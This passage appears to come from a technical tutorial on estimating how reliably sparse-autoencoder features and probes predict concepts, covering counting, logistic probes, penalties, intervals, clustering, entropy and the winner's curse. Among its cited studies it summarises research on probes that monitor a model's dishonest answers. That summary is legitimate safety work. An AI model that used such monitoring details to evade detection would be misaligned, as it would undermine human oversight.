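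The reference value of 0.693 applies only to balanced data. For a rare concept, a loss well below 0.693 can still be worse than the loss from predicting the base rate for every token. In the worked example, predicting the base rate of 0.01 gives a loss of 0.056, and the fitted probe lowers it to 0.031.

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues caution that differences in probe loss don't necessarily reflect how interpretable or well aligned the features are. In their own results, removing one of SPARC's training terms lowered the probe loss on all three models, even though it reduced the agreement across models in what each feature stands for from 0.80 to 0.73.

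*Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a different score, the ROC-AUC of a logistic probe fitted to a single feature. For concepts such as laughter, the study first fits a logistic regression to all SAE features, picks the feature with the largest average weight, and fits a new probe to that feature alone. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. The study interprets a high value as a sign that the feature carries most of the information separating the two classes.

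ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores. The logistic curve preserves the order of the feature values, or reverses it if w is negative, so the fit affects ROC-AUC only through the sign of w. The feature in the worked example has an ROC-AUC of 0.80. An on/off feature that fired on 80% of the concept tokens and 20% of the others would also have an ROC-AUC of 0.80, but its P(c|f) would be only 0.04.

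### When the probe returns the counted proportion

To compare a probe with a count, we have to look at its fitted probabilities. At the minimum of the loss both slopes are zero, which gives two conditions:

Σ (y − p) = 0 and Σ z(y − p) = 0.

Suppose z is either 0 or 1 and the fit has no penalty. All active tokens then share one fitted probability, p₁ = σ(w + b), and all inactive tokens share another, p₀ = σ(b). Inactive tokens contribute nothing to the second condition because their z is zero, so it becomes

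600 − 800p₁ = 0, or p₁ = 600/800 = 0.75.

Subtracting the second condition from the first leaves only the inactive tokens:

400 − 99,200p₀ = 0, or p₀ = 400/99,200 = 0.0040.

The intercept is the log odds on inactive tokens, b = ln(400/98,800) = −5.51. On active tokens the log odds are ln(600/200) = 1.10, so w = 1.10 + 5.51 = 6.61. With these weights, the probe's output on active tokens is σ(6.61 − 5.51) = 0.75. The same argument works for any table whose four cells are all above zero. If a cell is zero, at least one of the two proportions is 0 or 1, and no finite weights can reproduce it.

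With an on/off input, the probe is a slower way to compute k/n. It uses the same threshold and unit as the count and has the same labelling errors. The weight w also shows that the odds of the concept are about 741 (e^6.61) times as high on active tokens as on inactive ones. However, w can't replace P(c|f), because it also depends on how often the concept occurs where the feature is inactive.

The equivalence fails once the regression has several features. If a second feature were an exact copy of the first, the unpenalised fit could divide the weight of 6.61 between them in any proportion, and we could not recover the 0.75 from either weight alone. *SAE-Audit*, which predicts the outcomes of clinical trials from on/off SAE features, uses the two methods for different purposes. It selects features by fitting a logistic regression on all of them, with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly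 zero. To describe a feature's effect, it uses counting and reports the share of trials with the outcome among those where the feature is present, minus the share among all trials. It describes a difference of at least 0.25 as "overwhelmingly more often".

### What the probe matches when activations are graded

With graded activations, the second condition no longer gives the plain proportion. If z is zero on inactive tokens and positive on active ones, only the active tokens contribute:

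Σ zy = Σ zp, summed over active tokens.

Dividing both sides by the sum of z shows that, on active tokens, the average fitted probability equals the average label when both are weighted by activation strength. A token with an activation of 4 counts four times as much as one with an activation of 1.

The unweighted averages need not agree. Suppose the quarters of the active tokens described earlier, with 80, 150, 180 and 190 concept tokens out of 200, had strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The weighted share of concept tokens would be 0.84, and the weighted average of the fitted probe's predictions would have to match that instead of the 0.75 from counting.

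The first condition still applies to the whole corpus, so the fitted probabilities must add up to 1,000, the number of concept tokens. Any shortfall on the active tokens therefore means an equal excess on the inactive ones. If the average fitted probability on active tokens were 0.70, they would account for 560 concept tokens instead of 600, and the probability on each inactive token would rise from 0.0040 to 0.0044. That increase is easy to miss, but it corresponds to an error of five percentage points on the active tokens.

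The mismatch arises because a single straight line in log odds has to fit both the inactive tokens and all the active strengths. If the true log odds follow such a line, the probe and the count estimate the same average, apart from chance error. Fitting the probe only to the 800 active tokens also removes the mismatch. The first condition then covers just those tokens, so the average fitted probability is exactly 0.75, and the curve still shows how the probability changes with strength. However, this version gives no information about tokens where the feature is inactive.

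With pre-activations like those of Gao and colleagues, inactive tokens no longer have a value of zero, so the weighted equality holds only across all tokens. It is even less closely tied to the tokens on which the feature fires.

### What a penalty does to the probability

Many fits are not unpenalised. The documentation of scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* notes that the software applies a penalty by default, and the default is an L2 penalty, which charges for the square of the weight. The solver then minimises

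Σ [cross-entropy of each example] + w²/(2C).

A smaller C means a stronger penalty, and setting C to infinity removes it. The default is C = 1.0, which SPARC also used.

The default solver leaves the intercept unpenalised, so the first condition survives and the average fitted probability still equals the base rate. The second condition changes to Σ z(y − p) = w/C. For the on/off feature in the worked example, this gives

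p₁ = 0.75 − w/(800C).

Since w is positive, the fitted probability on active tokens is below the counted proportion. As the penalty grows, w shrinks towards zero, and the probability on every token approaches the base rate of 0.01. Another of the library's solvers, liblinear, also penalises the intercept, so with it a very strong penalty pulls every probability towards 0.5.

With 800 active tokens and C = 1, the penalty only lowers p₁ from 0.75 to 0.742. If the corpus shrinks to 1,000 tokens with the same proportions, the feature fires on 8 tokens, 6 of which carry the concept. Counting still gives 0.75, but the penalised probe gives 0.27 because the 8 active tokens contribute too little to the loss to offset the penalty on a large weight.

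SPARC's smallest tasks fall between these cases. With 50 positive images, the training set has about 35 positives and 35 negatives. If a feature fires on 28 of the positives and 7 of the negatives, counting gives 0.80 and the penalised probe gives 0.74. The penalty moves the probe's estimate towards 0.5 because that is the base rate in a balanced sample.

Shrinkage also depends on the feature's numerical scale. Suppose the feature in the full corpus takes the value 0.1 when active instead of 1. An unpenalised probe makes the weight ten times larger, 66.1 instead of 6.61, and p₁ stays at 0.75. In a penalised probe, that larger weight incurs 100 times the penalty, so p₁ falls to 0.27, the same value as when the corpus was 100 times smaller. For fixed proportions, shrinkage depends only on the product of C, the number of tokens and the square of the scale.

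This is a problem when researchers compare features, because a feature with small activations can look like a weaker predictor only because of its units. Activation scales also differ greatly between models, as the thresholds of 0.1 and 100 in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* showed. For a related family of models, scikit-learn recommends standardising the inputs (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation) so that the penalty "treats features equally". In the 1,000-token example, the standard deviation is only 0.089, so standardising widens the gap between inactive and active from 1 to 11.2, and the penalised probability recovers from 0.27 to 0.74.

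Researchers who want to read a probe's output as P(c|f) should turn off the penalty where the data allow it, or at least report C and the scale of the feature. The penalty matters less if they only want to rank examples by one feature, because any positive weight gives the same ranking.

### Estimating the activation distributions instead

A logistic probe models the probability of the concept at each activation directly. The generative route works in the other direction: it estimates how activations are distributed when the concept is present and when it is absent, then applies Bayes' theorem. If f₁(z) and f₀(z) are the two densities,

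P(c|z) = f₁(z)P(c) / [f₁(z)P(c) + f₀(z)(1 − P(c))].

Counting labels and fitting a logistic probe can give the same curve. Suppose the feature's activation z is normally distributed both when the concept is present and when it is absent, with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same variance s². The z² terms in the log odds then cancel, leaving a linear function of z with slope (μ₁ − μ₀)/s², which is the logistic model.

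If the variances differ, the z² terms remain, and the probability can rise and then fall as the activation increases. For example, a neuron's activations might average 5 whether or not the concept is present, but have a standard deviation of 1 when it is present and 3 when it is absent. If the concept is present half of the time, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 0.75 at an activation of 5 and 0.05 at an activation of 8. A logistic probe would have a slope of zero, because the two means are equal, and return 0.5 everywhere. The generative approach therefore suits neurons like those in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, where a concept can correspond to activations in the middle of a neuron's range.

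Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, used this method on neurons and SAE features from two language models. Their data had several classes, such as the world, sports, business and science topics of news articles. For each feature, they estimated one smoothed density per class. They then calculated the probability of a class at a given activation by dividing that class's density by the sum of all the class densities.

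Unlike P(c|f), that calculation compares the labelled classes only with one another, so it can distinguish sports from business but not sports from all other text. It also assumes that every class is equally likely beforehand, but the study also tests parts of speech, some of which are far more common than others. In the worked example, assuming that the concept is as likely to be present as absent would raise its probability on active tokens from 0.75 to 0.997.

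A true base rate may not be necessary for the study's purpose, which is to remove a concept from a model. The method multiplies each activation by one minus the probability of the target class, so an activation with a probability of 0.9 keeps a tenth of its strength. It does this only within 2.5 standard deviations of the class's mean activation, because density estimates are unreliable where there are few examples. If the distribution is normal, this range includes almost 99% of the class's activations, but the strongest ones lie outside it and stay unchanged.

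This method did less damage to the model's general ability to predict text than the other removal methods that Fereidouni and colleagues compared. It also targeted the concept more selectively when applied to SAE features than to the original neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. These results support using the probabilities to decide how strongly to suppress an activation. They don't show that the probabilities are calibrated, because the researchers measured changes in the model's accuracy, confidence and text prediction and did not compare the estimated probabilities with observed frequencies.

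With the true base rate and a plain histogram for each density, the generative route turns back into counting. In the weakest quarter of the active tokens there are 80 of the 1,000 concept tokens and 120 of the 99,000 others. Bayes' theorem gives

(0.08 × 0.01) / (0.08 × 0.01 + 0.00121 × 0.99) = 0.40,

which is 80/200, the proportion that counting within that quarter gives. Smoothing the histogram shares information between neighbouring strengths, at the risk of blurring real differences between them. For an SAE feature, the value zero needs a probability of its own, because most tokens sit exactly there and a smooth density would spread them over small positive activations.

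## How the number of examples affects each estimate

If a concept is present on 600 of the 800 tokens where a feature is active, counting gives an estimate of 0.75. It gives the same estimate when the concept is present on 6 of 8 active tokens, but the estimate from 8 tokens is far less certain.

An estimate can go wrong through bias or through variance. Bias is the error that would remain if a researcher repeated the estimate on many fresh corpora and averaged the results. Variance is the scatter of the individual results around that average. For a feature fixed in advance, with independent active tokens, k/n has no bias: out of n firings, the expected number with the concept is n × P(c|f). (This fails for a feature picked because its count was high.) The scatter depends on n. Its usual measure is the standard error,

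√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the true P(c|f). If p is 0.75, the standard error is 0.015 with 800 firings and 0.153 with 8.

A larger corpus improves the estimate only if it contains more firings. Anglin (2026) makes this point about text classifiers in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* and calculates how many positive classifications a researcher needs. Estimating a proportion of 0.75 to within 0.05 at 95% confidence requires 285. The feature in the worked example fires 285 times in about 36,000 tokens, but a feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens would need 28.5 million tokens. Halving the margin to 0.025 requires about four times as many firings, 1,149.

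### Intervals for a counted proportion

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook version, the Wald interval, is p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors, where p̂ is k/n and the standard error is calculated with p̂ in place of p. For 6 of 8 it runs from 0.45 to 1.05, even though a probability can't exceed 1. For 5 of 5 it runs from 1.00 to 1.00. The interval has zero width whenever the observed rate is 0% or 100%, and *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns against it for this reason.

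This happens often when a good feature fires rarely. Suppose the true P(c|f) is 0.95 and the feature fires 8 times. The probability that all 8 tokens carry the concept is 0.95⁸, or 0.66, and in that case the Wald interval excludes the true value. Across all possible outcomes, the nominal 95% interval contains 0.95 only 34% of the time.

The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of from p̂. It keeps every p that satisfies

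(p̂ − p)² ≤ q² p(1 − p)/n, with q = 1.96.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) derives the limits by solving this as a quadratic equation in p:

[p̂ + q²/2n ± q√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + q²/4n²)] / (1 + q²/n).

The centre of the Wilson interval is a weighted average of p̂ and 0.5, as if the researcher had seen about four extra tokens, half of them with the concept. When 6 of 8 tokens have the concept, the centre is 0.67 and the interval runs from 0.41 to 0.93. In the example with a true value of 0.95 and 8 firings, the interval contains that value 94% of the time.

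The Clopper-Pearson interval, or exact interval, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the value of p at which k or more successes would have a probability of 0.025, and its upper limit is the value at which k or fewer successes would have that probability. For 5 of 5, the lower limit solves p⁵ = 0.025, which gives 0.48, and the upper limit is 1. Five correct firings out of five are therefore compatible with a feature that is right only half the time. For 6 of 8, the exact interval is 0.35 to 0.97.

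Anglin simulated these methods for samples of 10 to 250 observations and true proportions of 0.5 to 0.95. With fewer than 50 observations and a high true proportion, the Wald interval often contained that proportion less than 90% of the time, and in some cases 60% or less. The Wilson interval contained it close to 95% of the time, and the exact interval contained it at least 95% of the time in every case.

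Estimation is also difficult when the probability itself is tiny, as with the firing rate of a rare feature. Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, simulated an event with a probability of one in a million. With enough trials to expect five occurrences, the Wald interval contained the true value 87% of the time, the Wilson interval 96% and the exact interval 98%. With 30 expected occurrences, the figures were 93.1%, 94.5% and 95.5%. The Wilson interval's coverage can fall slightly below the nominal level, while the exact interval always reaches that level but is wider than necessary. Bai and Lam recommend the exact interval when guaranteed coverage matters and the Wilson interval otherwise.

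The rule for when to stop labelling also affects the estimate. k/n is unbiased if a researcher labels a fixed number of active tokens, such as 200, but too high on average if they continue until a set number of tokens carry the concept. In the extreme case of stopping at the first concept token, the estimate for a feature with a true P(c|f) of 0.75 would average 0.86. Bai and Lam also simulated this kind of stopping. When labelling stopped at five occurrences, the Wilson interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, compared with 95.0% for an exact interval adapted to the stopping rule.

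### Smoothing, lower bounds and minimum counts

Ranking features by k/n places one with 5 of 5 above one with 600 of 800, although the evidence for the second is much stronger. Additive smoothing reduces this problem by adding imaginary observations. Laplace smoothing, the usual form, adds one token with the concept and one without:

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

The estimate for 5 of 5 falls to 0.86 and that for 6 of 8 to 0.70, while 600 of 800 stays at 0.75. The estimates are now biased towards 0.5 by (1 − 2p)/(n + 2), where p is the true value and n is the number of firings. For p = 0.75 and n = 8, the bias is −0.05, but the estimates also vary less, and the root-mean-square error falls from 0.15 to 0.13.

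Smoothing towards 0.5 works badly for rare concepts. In the worked example, a feature unrelated to the concept has a P(c|f) of 0.01, the base rate. If it fires 8 times and never on the concept, Laplace smoothing gives an estimate of 0.10, a lift of 10. Smoothing towards the base rate instead, with the same weight of two tokens, gives (k + 2 × 0.01)/(n + 2) = 0.002. This estimate is also biased, but towards the base rate. For a feature that fires on the concept 6 times out of 8, it lowers the estimate from 0.75 to 0.60.

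A more cautious option is to score each feature by the low end of an interval. *Using Conservative Estimation for Conditional Probability instead of Ignoring Infrequent Case* (Kikuchi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2017) starts by treating all values of P(c|f) from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After k successes in n trials, the probability of θ is proportional to θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The score is the value that P(c|f) exceeds with 99% probability under this distribution.

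| Concept tokens / firings | k/n | Wilson 95% interval | Exact 95% interval | Laplace smoothing | 99% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 / 800 | 0.75 | 0.72–0.78 | 0.72–0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 6 / 8 | 0.75 | 0.41–0.93 | 0.35–0.97 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| 5 / 5 | 1.00 | 0.57–1.00 | 0.48–1.00 | 0.86 | 0.46 |

The lower bound ranks the feature with 800 firings first. It is deliberately biased downwards, especially for features that fire rarely. A rare feature would need the concept on 13 of 13 firings to score above a feature with the concept on 600 of 800. The lower bound is useful for making a list with few false discoveries, but it is a poor estimate of P(c|f) for any single feature.

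Kikuchi and colleagues tested the lower bound on 1,000 artificial records, each containing two cities and their prefectures, Japan's regional units. They ranked city-prefecture pairs by estimates of P(prefecture|city) to recover which prefecture each city belonged to. The data were very sparse, with only 5,934 occurrences across 4,469 candidate pairs. Ranking by the lower bound recovered more correct pairs than ranking by the plain proportion, whatever minimum count they required for the proportion. Requiring a minimum count improved the top of the list but lost correct pairs further down.

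Interpretability researchers use minimum counts too, as Tian and colleagues did. A rule based only on n leaves the proportions of the remaining features unbiased, but it may drop the features that respond to rare concepts. A rule based on k biases the proportions of the features it keeps. Suppose many features each fire 8 times with a true P(c|f) of 0.75, and a researcher keeps those with at least 6 concept tokens. The observed proportions of the features kept average 0.84.

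### Several firings from one document

All these intervals assume that tokens are independent, but features and labels cluster within documents. For example, a feature that fires incorrectly on one line of a program will probably also fire incorrectly on the next.

The standard correction is the design effect, the factor by which this dependence inflates the variance:

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of firings per document and ρ is the within-document correlation. Here ρ is the share of the variance in the labels of active tokens that lies between documents. If every document is either entirely right or entirely wrong, ρ is 1. If errors fall without regard to document, it is 0.

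Suppose the 800 firings come from 100 documents, 8 in each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, so the 800 firings carry about as much information as 800/4.5 ≈ 178 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.015 to 0.032, and the Wilson interval widens from 0.72–0.78 to 0.68–0.81. If the same firings came from only 10 documents, the design effect would be 40.5 and they would be equivalent to about 20 independent firings. The 0.5 is illustrative, and a researcher should estimate ρ from the labelled data.

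*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls it a first-order heuristic to put the reduced n into a binomial formula, because the design effect only approximates the variance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) avoids estimating ρ. Its clustered standard error takes the ordinary variance and adds the products of the errors of every pair of observations in the same cluster, divided by n²:

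SE² = SE²(independent) + (1/n²) Σ (yᵢ − p̂)(yⱼ − p̂), summed over ordered pairs i ≠ j within a document.

For example, suppose all 8 firings are correct in 75 documents and all 8 are wrong in the other 25. The first term is 0.00023 and the second is 0.00164, which gives a standard error of 0.043. 100 independent observations would give the same standard error, so each document counts as one observation.

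Resampling by document needs no formula for the variance:

1. Draw as many documents as the corpus contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the active tokens of each document drawn.
3. Calculate k/n.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

If every firing in the corpus carries the concept, every resample gives an estimate of 1.00 and the interval again has zero width. To avoid this, Anglin adds one artificial cluster, containing one success and one failure, before resampling. Another variant, the hierarchical bootstrap, also resamples the observations inside each cluster drawn.

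Anglin tested these methods on simulated texts grouped by author, with a within-author correlation of about 0.1. With 20 authors and about 30 texts each, and with the artificial cluster added, intervals from resampling whole authors contained the true value 91.7% of the time, and those from the hierarchical version 94.7%. An Agresti-Coull interval (a simplified version of Wilson's) contained it 93.0% of the time with the reduced n, and 94.7% after a further correction for the small number of authors. With about three texts per author, resampling whole authors did well, and the hierarchical version gave slightly too wide intervals. The choice of method therefore matters most when a few documents supply most of the firings.

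Counting each document once also deals with the dependence, but it changes the quantity being estimated. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. We cannot calculate the rate per response, which is what users experience, from those figures. Similarly, the share of documents where a feature is right at least once is little help in estimating P(c|f) per token.

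The usual standard errors for a logistic regression probe also assume independent examples, so a researcher can instead estimate uncertainty by resampling documents and refitting the probe each time. The training and test sets should contain different documents, or the probe may score well by learning peculiarities of the texts that appear in both.

### Small samples and the weight of a probe

With an on/off input and no penalty, a single-feature probe returns k/n as its probability on active tokens. For a feature fixed in advance, this probability is also unbiased, but the weight w is biased.

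Sampling error in P(c|f) pushes the estimated log odds away from zero on average, because the curve that turns probabilities into log odds gets steeper towards 0 and 1. Suppose the true P(c|f) is 0.75, and two samples of 8 firings give 7/8 and 5/8. These estimates average 0.75, but their log odds are 1.95 and 0.51, which average 1.23, while the log odds of 0.75 are 1.10. The overestimate raises the log odds more than the underestimate lowers them. When the true probability is below 0.5, the average log odds are too low instead.

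The weight is the log odds on active tokens minus the log odds on inactive ones, so overestimating the first and underestimating the second both enlarge it. In the 1,000-token corpus, 6 of 8 active tokens and 4 of 992 inactive tokens carry the concept. A first-order approximation gives a bias of +0.17 for the active log odds and −0.12 for the inactive ones. The estimate of the true weight, 6.61, would be about 0.29 too high on average, which inflates the odds ratio by about a third. More generally, *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018) notes that the bias of logistic coefficients is roughly proportional to the coefficients.

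That approximation leaves out samples in which a cell of the table is empty, which makes the weight infinite. This would happen in about 12% of corpora like this one, mostly because all 8 active tokens carry the concept. An empty cell is a partial form of separation. In complete separation, the probe classifies every training example correctly. Software then either fails to converge or stops at a large weight that depends on its settings. For an on/off feature, the fitted probability still approaches k/n, so it remains usable when the weight is meaningless.

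Graded inputs make complete separation more likely in small samples. For example, suppose a sample has three concept tokens and three others, and a feature unrelated to the concept has a different value on each of the six. Of the 20 equally likely ways to place the concept tokens in the ranking, two put all three at the top or bottom. The feature therefore separates the classes perfectly 10% of the time, and when it does, the fitted curve becomes a step from 0 to 1. Inputs with thousands of dimensions make separation even easier.

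Firth's correction reduces the bias and prevents infinite weights. It adds half the log-determinant of the information matrix to the log-likelihood. For logistic regression, this matrix is the curvature of the total loss. The added term is largest when the fitted probabilities are near 0.5, so it pulls them away from 0 and 1. *Conjugate priors and bias reduction for logistic regression models* (2022) cites a proof by Kosmidis and Firth that the corrected estimates are always finite.

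For a single on/off feature, the correction amounts to adding 0.5 to each of the four cells of the table. In the 1,000-token corpus, this lowers the weight from 6.61 to 6.35 and the probability on active tokens from 0.75 to 6.5/9, or 0.72. When 5 of 5 active tokens have the concept, the probability falls from 1 to 5.5/6, or 0.92. The default L2 penalty has a much larger effect, lowering the same 0.75 to 0.27.

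Correcting the weight therefore biases the probability. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a table in which the outcome occurs in 5 of 100 cases without a risk factor and in 1 of 5 cases with it. Ordinary logistic regression returns the observed rates of 5% and 20%, while Firth's correction gives 5.44% and 25%. In the paper's simulations with ten predictors, the correction overestimated the overall rate of a rare outcome by up to 19.4%.

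One of their repairs, called FLIC, keeps Firth's weights and adjusts the intercept until the average prediction matches the observed rate. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) uses it for trials where separation would prevent an ordinary fit. FLIC corrects the average over the whole dataset, which may not improve the estimate of P(c|f). In the 1,000-token corpus, Firth's correction predicts 10.27 concept tokens instead of 10. FLIC removes the excess by lowering all the probabilities, so the probability on active tokens falls from 0.72 to 0.71, further from the counted 0.75.

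For an on/off feature, a researcher who wants the probability should therefore report k/n with an interval, and use Firth's correction only when they want the weight. With graded activations, k/n cannot replace the curve, and some penalty may be necessary. Ridge regression, which uses the L2 penalty, gave the smallest typical error in predicted probabilities in all but one of Puhr and colleagues' simulated scenarios. It reduced this error by introducing bias, strongly overestimating small probabilities and underestimating large ones.

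### Probes trained on a handful of positive examples

A researcher may have only a few examples of a rare concept. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, study this problem for monitoring, where a developer might have thousands of records of good behaviour and a few of deception. They trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples in two tasks: detecting spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9b, with 1,750 negative examples, and detecting dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with 340 negatives. They repeated each experiment with 10 random seeds and compared the results with training on equal numbers of positives and negatives.

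Across the five best probes, the extra negatives raised ROC-AUC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. The share of positives detected at a 1% false-alarm rate rose by 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the ROC-AUC gains were only 0.000 on spam and 0.007 on honesty. The benefit did not clearly carry over to text-message spam, where the probes trained with 1 to 10 positives gained 0.012 in ROC-AUC but the share of positives they detected fell by 3.1 percentage points.

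Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional spam from the few real examples. Doubling the positives this way raised ROC-AUC by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Ten or twenty times as many synthetic examples made performance worse overall, possibly because the probes learned the language model's writing style.

Most of these probes used the whole activation vector, and the SAE versions used 1,024 features chosen for their difference in average activation between the classes. The results therefore do not show that a single-feature probe would work with so few positives. They also measure how well the probes rank examples. The test sets contained equal numbers of positives and negatives, and the linear and SAE probes were trained with equal weight on both classes, so their outputs are not estimates of P(c|f) at the true base rate. Tyagi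 and Heimersheim caution that spam is an easy concept for current models.

### Mutual information and entropy

Log odds are one of several quantities that acquire a bias when a researcher calculates them from an unbiased proportion. Another is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of the lift:

PMI = ln(P(c|f)/P(c)).

In the worked example, the log of the ratio between P(c|f) and the base rate is ln 75, or 4.32. The logarithm is steeper at low values, so underestimating P(c|f) changes the result more than overestimating it by the same amount, and the average estimate is too low. The bias is about −(1 − p)/2np, where p is P(c|f) and n is the number of firings. For 8 firings at p = 0.75, that is −0.02. Estimating the base rate adds an error in the opposite direction when the concept is rare in the sample. With only 10 concept tokens in 1,000, that error is about +0.05, so the total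 bias is about +0.03.

These biases are small compared with the noise. The bigger problem is that PMI does not account for the amount of evidence. A feature with 5 of 5 gets ln 100, or 4.61, and outranks the feature with 600 of 800. *Improving Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI) by Incorporating Significant Co-occurrence* (2013) makes this criticism of PMI between words and adds that the measure overvalues rare pairs. Lift also favors rare pairs, and more data would not change this, because it follows from the definition. *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information* (2022) suggests Bayesian estimates where counts are low, which deal with the noise but still favor rare events.

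Entropy measures how mixed a feature is. Suppose each firing belongs to one of K concepts, with probabilities p₁ to p_K. The entropy is

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ,

which is zero if the feature responds to one concept and ln K if it responds equally to all of them. The plug-in estimate replaces each pⱼ with the observed frequency. As *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) notes, these frequencies are unbiased but the entropy calculated from them is too low on average.

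The size of the shortfall follows from the curvature of −p ln p, whose second derivative is −1/p. An observed frequency has variance p(1 − p)/n. Half the product of the two is −(1 − p)/2n, the average error from one concept. Summing over all K concepts, whose probabilities add up to 1, gives

bias ≈ −(K − 1)/2n.

*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives the same result. With two concepts, the bias is about −0.06 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) for 8 firings and −0.0006 nats for 800. For comparison, the true entropy is 0.56 nats when P(c|f) = 0.75.

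Rare features therefore look purer than they are. A feature that responds equally to ten concepts has an entropy of 2.30 nats, but 8 firings can cover at most 8 of them, so the estimated entropy cannot exceed ln 8, or 2.08 nats. A feature that has fired once has an estimated entropy of zero, however many concepts it responds to.

The Miller-Madow correction adds (K − 1)/2n to the plug-in entropy estimate, where K is the number of concepts observed. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), which samples five answers at a time, this adds 0.1 nats when there are two distinct answers. The correction only works if n is much larger than K. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied it to mutual information. The plug-in estimate of mutual information is biased upwards because the calculation subtracts an entropy. In well-sampled cases the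 correction averaged 0.114 bits, less than the variation between training runs. In poorly sampled cases it averaged 3.739 bits and drove some estimates as low as −3.169, although mutual information cannot be negative. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) shows theoretically that the plug-in estimate is reliable in the worst case only when samples far outnumber categories.

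In *CoE*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use an entropy of this kind to score channels in image models. For each channel, they collect a fixed number of the image patches that activate it most, have a vision-language model list the concepts in each patch, and merge descriptions that mean the same thing. They then calculate the entropy of the concept frequencies and divide it by its maximum. Fixing the number of patches prevents rare channels from looking purer just because they have fewer examples. The remaining bias depends on K and tends to be larger for channels that respond to many concepts. Yu and colleagues also add artificial concepts when a channel has too few distinct ones, so the formula −(K − 1)/2n does not apply directly to their score.

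## Choosing the best feature among thousands

Researchers often start with a concept and search a whole autoencoder for the feature that predicts it best. If they pick the feature with the highest estimate of P(c|f), that estimate will be too high on average, even if the same method is unbiased for a feature chosen in advance. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

### Why the highest estimate is too high

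A feature is more likely to rank first in a search when sampling error raises its score, so the top feature's score overestimates its true predictive strength on average.

Suppose a concept is present on 10% of tokens and 100,000 features have nothing to do with it. Each feature fires five times, independently. The probability that all five firings land on the concept is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, so we should expect about one feature with a perfect record. The probability of at least three is

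10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856,

which gives about 856 features with an estimate of 0.60 or more. The true P(c|f) of every one of them is 0.10.

Searching over concepts as well makes this worse. With 100 concepts, each present on 10% of tokens, there are 10 million feature-concept pairs. About 100 of them will match perfectly, and about 85,600 will match in at least three firings. If the labels are independent of one another, 58% of these meaningless features will match at least one concept in at least three firings.

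Such coincidences produce a much lower P(c|f) when features fire more often. At the worked example's 1% base rate, about one in 100,000 unrelated features that each fire 800 times would fire on the concept 23 times or more. Since 23 out of 800 is a P(c|f) of only about 0.03, a search through thousands of features could not produce 600 out of 800 by luck.

Features that do predict the concept also suffer from the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies the choice among proposed changes to an AI system, gives the expected overstatement for normally distributed values as

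(1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured values, h² is the share of their variance that comes from true differences, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates (3.24 for 1,000). Suppose the true values of 1,000 features average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and each feature fires about 100 times, which adds a sampling error of 0.05. Then σ is 0.071 and h² is 0.5. The top-scoring feature's estimate will be about 0.729, but its true value will average only 0.615.

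The best feature in this group would have a true value of about 0.662, and the search will often miss it. The winning estimate is 0.11 above the chosen feature's own true value and 0.07 above the best true value. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes these two comparisons in the context of randomised experiments. A researcher who intends to use the chosen feature needs the first figure, 0.11.

A cut-off has a similar effect even without a ranking. If a feature's true value is one standard error below the cut-off, it will pass in 16% of samples, and in those samples its estimate will be 1.53 standard errors too high on average. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* (Forde, Hemani and Ferguson, 2023) calls the two effects ranking bias and selection bias. Geneticists often test close to a million variants at once, and the associations they find tend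 to shrink when another study repeats the measurement.

### Searching with probes and tuned thresholds

Fitting probes has the same problem. Gao and colleagues keep the lowest loss across all features, so they minimise over the choice of feature as well as over w and b. Each probe has two parameters, but searching over features adds more flexibility.

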